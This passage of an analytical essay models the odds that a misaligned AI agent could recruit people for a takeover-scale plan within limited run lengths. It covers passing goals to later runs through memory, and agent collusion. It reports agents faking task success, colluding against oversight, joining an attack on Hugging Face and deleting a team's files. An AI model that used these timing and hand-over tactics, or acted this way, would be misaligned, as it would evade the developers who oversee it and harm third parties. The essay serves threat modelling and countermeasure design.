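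The agent could also compromise by asking four people a day until each stage is full. This takes about 13 days on average and has a 49% chance of filling the roles without a report. So most of the 37 days are unnecessary, and an agent with two or three weeks can be nearly as cautious as one with unlimited time.

The table gives the chance that the plan succeeds for two run lengths and two reaction times.

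| How the agent asks | One-week run, one-day reaction | One-week run, two-week reaction | One-month run, one-day reaction | One-month run, two-week reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person at a time | 0% | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| Four people a day | 0% | 0% | 49% | 96% |
| 25 at once for each stage | 31% | 83% | 31% | 83% |

A three-day run is too short for any of these methods, even with no refusals or reports, because the work alone takes four days. If the two stages could happen at the same time, the plan would take exactly three days. An agent that asked 50 people on the first morning would then have about a 35% chance of success with a one-day reaction time.

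Even in a month-long run, an agent that asks one person at a time has only a 23% chance of filling the roles early enough. The 83% in the bottom row is a little too low for a month-long run, because an agent that got too few acceptances would have time to ask more people.

Run length decides the outcome for runs of between three days and a week, but reaction time matters more for longer runs. With a one-day reaction time, extending the run from a week to a month raises the agent's best chance from 31% to 49%, and even an endless run would not raise it above 52%. If the reaction takes two weeks instead of one day, the best chance in a one-week run rises from 31% to 83%. Developers who want to stop such a plan would therefore gain more from acting on reports within a day than from cutting a month-long run to a week.

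### Which numbers change the answer

Small changes in timing can matter a great deal when a plan barely fits within the run. If people took three days to answer instead of one, the six-day plan would take ten days and no longer fit into a week. Adding a third stage of the same length would bring the original plan to nine days. Neither change would matter much in a month-long run.

The assumption that everyone answers after one day favours the agent. The agent could stop waiting for slow people the next morning and ask others, but the slow ones could still report the request.

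The reporting rate matters in a run of any length. With a one-day reaction time, a plan that asks 25 people at once for each stage would succeed about 75% of the time if the rate were 0.2% instead of 2%, and less than 1% of the time if it were 10%.

Both rates also depend on the request. A plan of ordinary errands, which give people little to report, might easily fit into a week. If the agent openly asked for help taking control from people, it would probably get far fewer acceptances and more reports.

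Adding one person whom nobody can replace, and who has an 80% chance of agreeing, lowers the 31% chance to about 25%. But if that person takes ten days to decide, the plan cannot succeed within a week, however many other people agree. A takeover-scale plan probably needs several people with authority, and the time they take to decide may be a bigger obstacle than their willingness to agree.

### The danger of multiplying guesses

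Estimates like the 31% come from multiplying several guesses together. Yudkowsky warns in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that this often makes an event look much less likely than it is. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the overall chance about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance was still only 25% by Silver's figures, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

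Yudkowsky describes three errors people make when they estimate a plan's chances stage by stage. They forget that each stage's probability should assume the earlier stages succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 1, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look impossible.

All three errors could affect the ten-role example. The calculation treats the reporting rate as known, but filling the first stage without a report gives the agent evidence that the rate is lower. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody would report the request and a 50% chance that 4% of people would. If the agent asks one person at a time, it has a 77% chance of filling the first five roles without a report. If it succeeds, its chance of filling the next five without a report is 84%, because it is now more likely that nobody would report the request.

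The agent also has to find enough candidates, write a believable message and have a way to pay. A capable agent would rarely fail at any of these, and one that had managed two would probably manage the third. Treating them as separate stages, each with an 80% chance, would lower the 31% to 16% and make the plan look weaker than it is.

Alternative plans help the agent less than they may seem to. Three separate plans like this one, each with a 31% chance of success, would give the agent a 67% chance that at least one succeeds only if the plans failed independently. But a report about any one of them usually leads somebody to stop the agent, which ends all three. If the agent tried all three at once, 150 people would know about them, and the chance that nobody reported anything would be about 5%.

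Trying the plans in turn is safer but raises the chance of success only slightly, from 31% to about 33% with a one-day reaction time and a long enough run. A second plan helps only when the first fails because too few people accepted, since a report would stop the agent before it could try the second. The second plan would help much more if the operator ignored reports or stopped only the reported plan.

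Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay dispute that multiplying stages is a fallacy. One quotes a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting contest, who recalled that the best forecasters used the method all the time. Others object that calling it a fallacy makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) describes the pattern as "a way to screw up predictive modeling". Kaufman had already revised his model, removing steps he thought very likely to succeed and most of the allowance for unknown problems. This seems a sensible way to use the method, since it leaves fewer places for excessive caution to build up.

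People can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to success and giving each a modest chance. Ten independent routes with a 20% chance each would make success 89% likely. But if all ten depend on the same untested assumption, such as people never noticing anything odd, the true figure could be much lower.

### Passing the plan to a later run

An agent whose run is about to end could leave notes for the next one. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmful goals can survive such a hand-over, using 20 invented scenarios and 11 models. In each scenario, one agent had a prompt that made it misbehave but lacked a tool or permission it needed to carry out the harmful action. A later agent had the means to act, an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task. The only information it received from the earlier agent was what that agent had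 saved in memory.

When the earlier agent's prompt stated the harmful goal outright, the later agent carried it out in 58% of runs. Some of these prompts also included hints that the goal should continue into later sessions. When the prompt described only what the earlier agent valued, with no instruction to do anything harmful or leave notes, the later agent carried out the harmful goal in 18% of runs.

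Every model passed a harmful goal along in at least one scenario, and goals could persist through 100 sessions of unrelated work. An agent that worked one session a day could therefore retain a plan for more than three months, which is longer than most people take to answer a request.

These results show that a later run can help carry out an earlier run's plan without sharing its goal. In one scenario, the note described a team's folder of documents as a security risk. While doing a routine task, the later agent deleted the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating instructions. The agent had no harmful goal of its own, but the deletion looked reasonable to it, so it acted much like an unwitting helper.

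A plan with human steps would be harder to hand over to another agent. The later agents in the experiment needed to take only one harmful action, using tools they already had. An agent taking over a half-finished plan would need to know who had agreed, what each person had been told and who was late, and it would need to keep going if someone refused. Luna failed to keep track of even its own staff handbook while running a shop.

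Each further hand-over also gives a later agent another chance to ignore the notes or raise an alarm. If three hand-overs each had a 58% chance of working, all three would work about 20% of the time. At 18% each, the chance would be below 1%. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because an agent that accepted the notes once would probably accept them again.

The prompts made the agents in the experiment misbehave. Das and colleagues note that current safety-trained models do not generally pursue harmful goals, so the 58% and 18% indicate what could happen after an agent has acquired such a goal, not how often an ordinary agent would try to pass one on.

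A later agent can also pick up a goal from a record of earlier work, even if nobody left it a note. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to favour the environment. Most newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds. But when some of them took over from a weaker model that had already drifted from that goal, they continued its mistake. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment.

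Some models recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but failed to sell the shares that the earlier model had bought. An agent could keep a harmful arrangement going in the same way, simply because it was already in place. But the same tendency could damage a plan, since a later agent might copy an earlier agent's errors. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and they varied so much that the result is weak evidence about any particular model in use today.

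Developers can reduce the risk of harmful goals passing from one run to another by checking or removing what a run leaves behind, but neither measure fully prevented it in tests by Das and colleagues. On a subset of those tests, harmful goals passed to a later agent in 71% of runs. Having another AI check the memories reduced this to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11% but did not eliminate it, because many agents saved their goals in ordinary files instead.

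Starting every run from nothing is also expensive because, as *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* points out, the developer pays agents to work out the same things again. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* suggests several compromises. Developers could keep separate memories for different groups of agents, delete memories from time to time, or use a copy of the model with no memory to watch the others. That copy would be less likely to absorb a harmful goal, but it might miss a bad action because it lacked the background.

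The people in a plan can also carry it from one run to the next. A reader commenting on Redwood's essay raised the possibility that people could act as an AI's long-term memory. Suppose the agent organising the village fair stops before the carpenter finishes the stall, and a week later the carpenter emails to arrange delivery. A new agent reading the inbox will learn about the order and probably accept the stall, even if the old agent's memory was wiped and it left no notes.

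This works best for ordinary arrangements. A new agent would probably pay for a stall it had no record of ordering, but a strange message from a helper in a harmful plan might lead it to ask its operator what was going on. The helper could then expose the plan by accident.

### Sharing the plan among several agents

Several agents could keep a plan going by starting and stopping at different times. They could also contact more people at once, although ten agents waiting for one committee would wait just as long as a single agent. But each agent would have to be willing to help, and any of them could report the others.

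As Redwood Research points out, an AI that cares only about its own reward would report another copy if that earned it a reward. Such an AI also has no obvious reason to spend its limited time on a plan that benefits another run.

Redwood Research doubts that this would protect people for long. One agent might develop an ambitious goal and spread it to others through shared files or messages. It could also promise to reward selfish agents after a takeover. The promise would be fairly believable if the plan looked likely to succeed, because giving them a high score would take almost no effort.

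A later agent might continue a plan to gain money, computing power or freedom from interruption even if it didn't share the first agent's final goal, because these are useful for nearly any aim. But it would then have no reason to hand the results back to the first agent. Two agents that wanted control for different purposes could compete for it.

The best evidence that separate agents can work together comes from the OpenAI test in July 2026 that Wijk and colleagues investigated. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks, many of them impossible, and meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They looked for ways to appear to have solved their tasks, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

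These agents cooperated without being given a shared plan, because many had the same problem, and they also seemed inclined to help each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, sometimes after other agents pressed them to. Many noticed that what they were doing was unethical, but none tried to alert a person.

This is evidence against expecting agents to report each other, but it is weaker than 1,200 independent decisions would be. About 95% of the agents ran on the same experimental model, so a single tendency in that model could explain most of what happened. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. Agents built on different models, or trained to report misconduct, might behave differently.

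The agents did not depend on any one run. They shared their research and assigned each other work. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved some things that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even if it were very long-lived. Das and colleagues add that later agents read and built on earlier agents' notes.

Still, the end of a run could slow the group down. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity in the attack then fell sharply, partly because the attack had done little to help the agents with their original tasks.

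The agents could move this quickly because they did not have to wait for people. The coordinators' runs all ended within about five days of the start of the test. If the coordinators had been organising the six-day version of the ten-role plan, another agent would have had to finish it.
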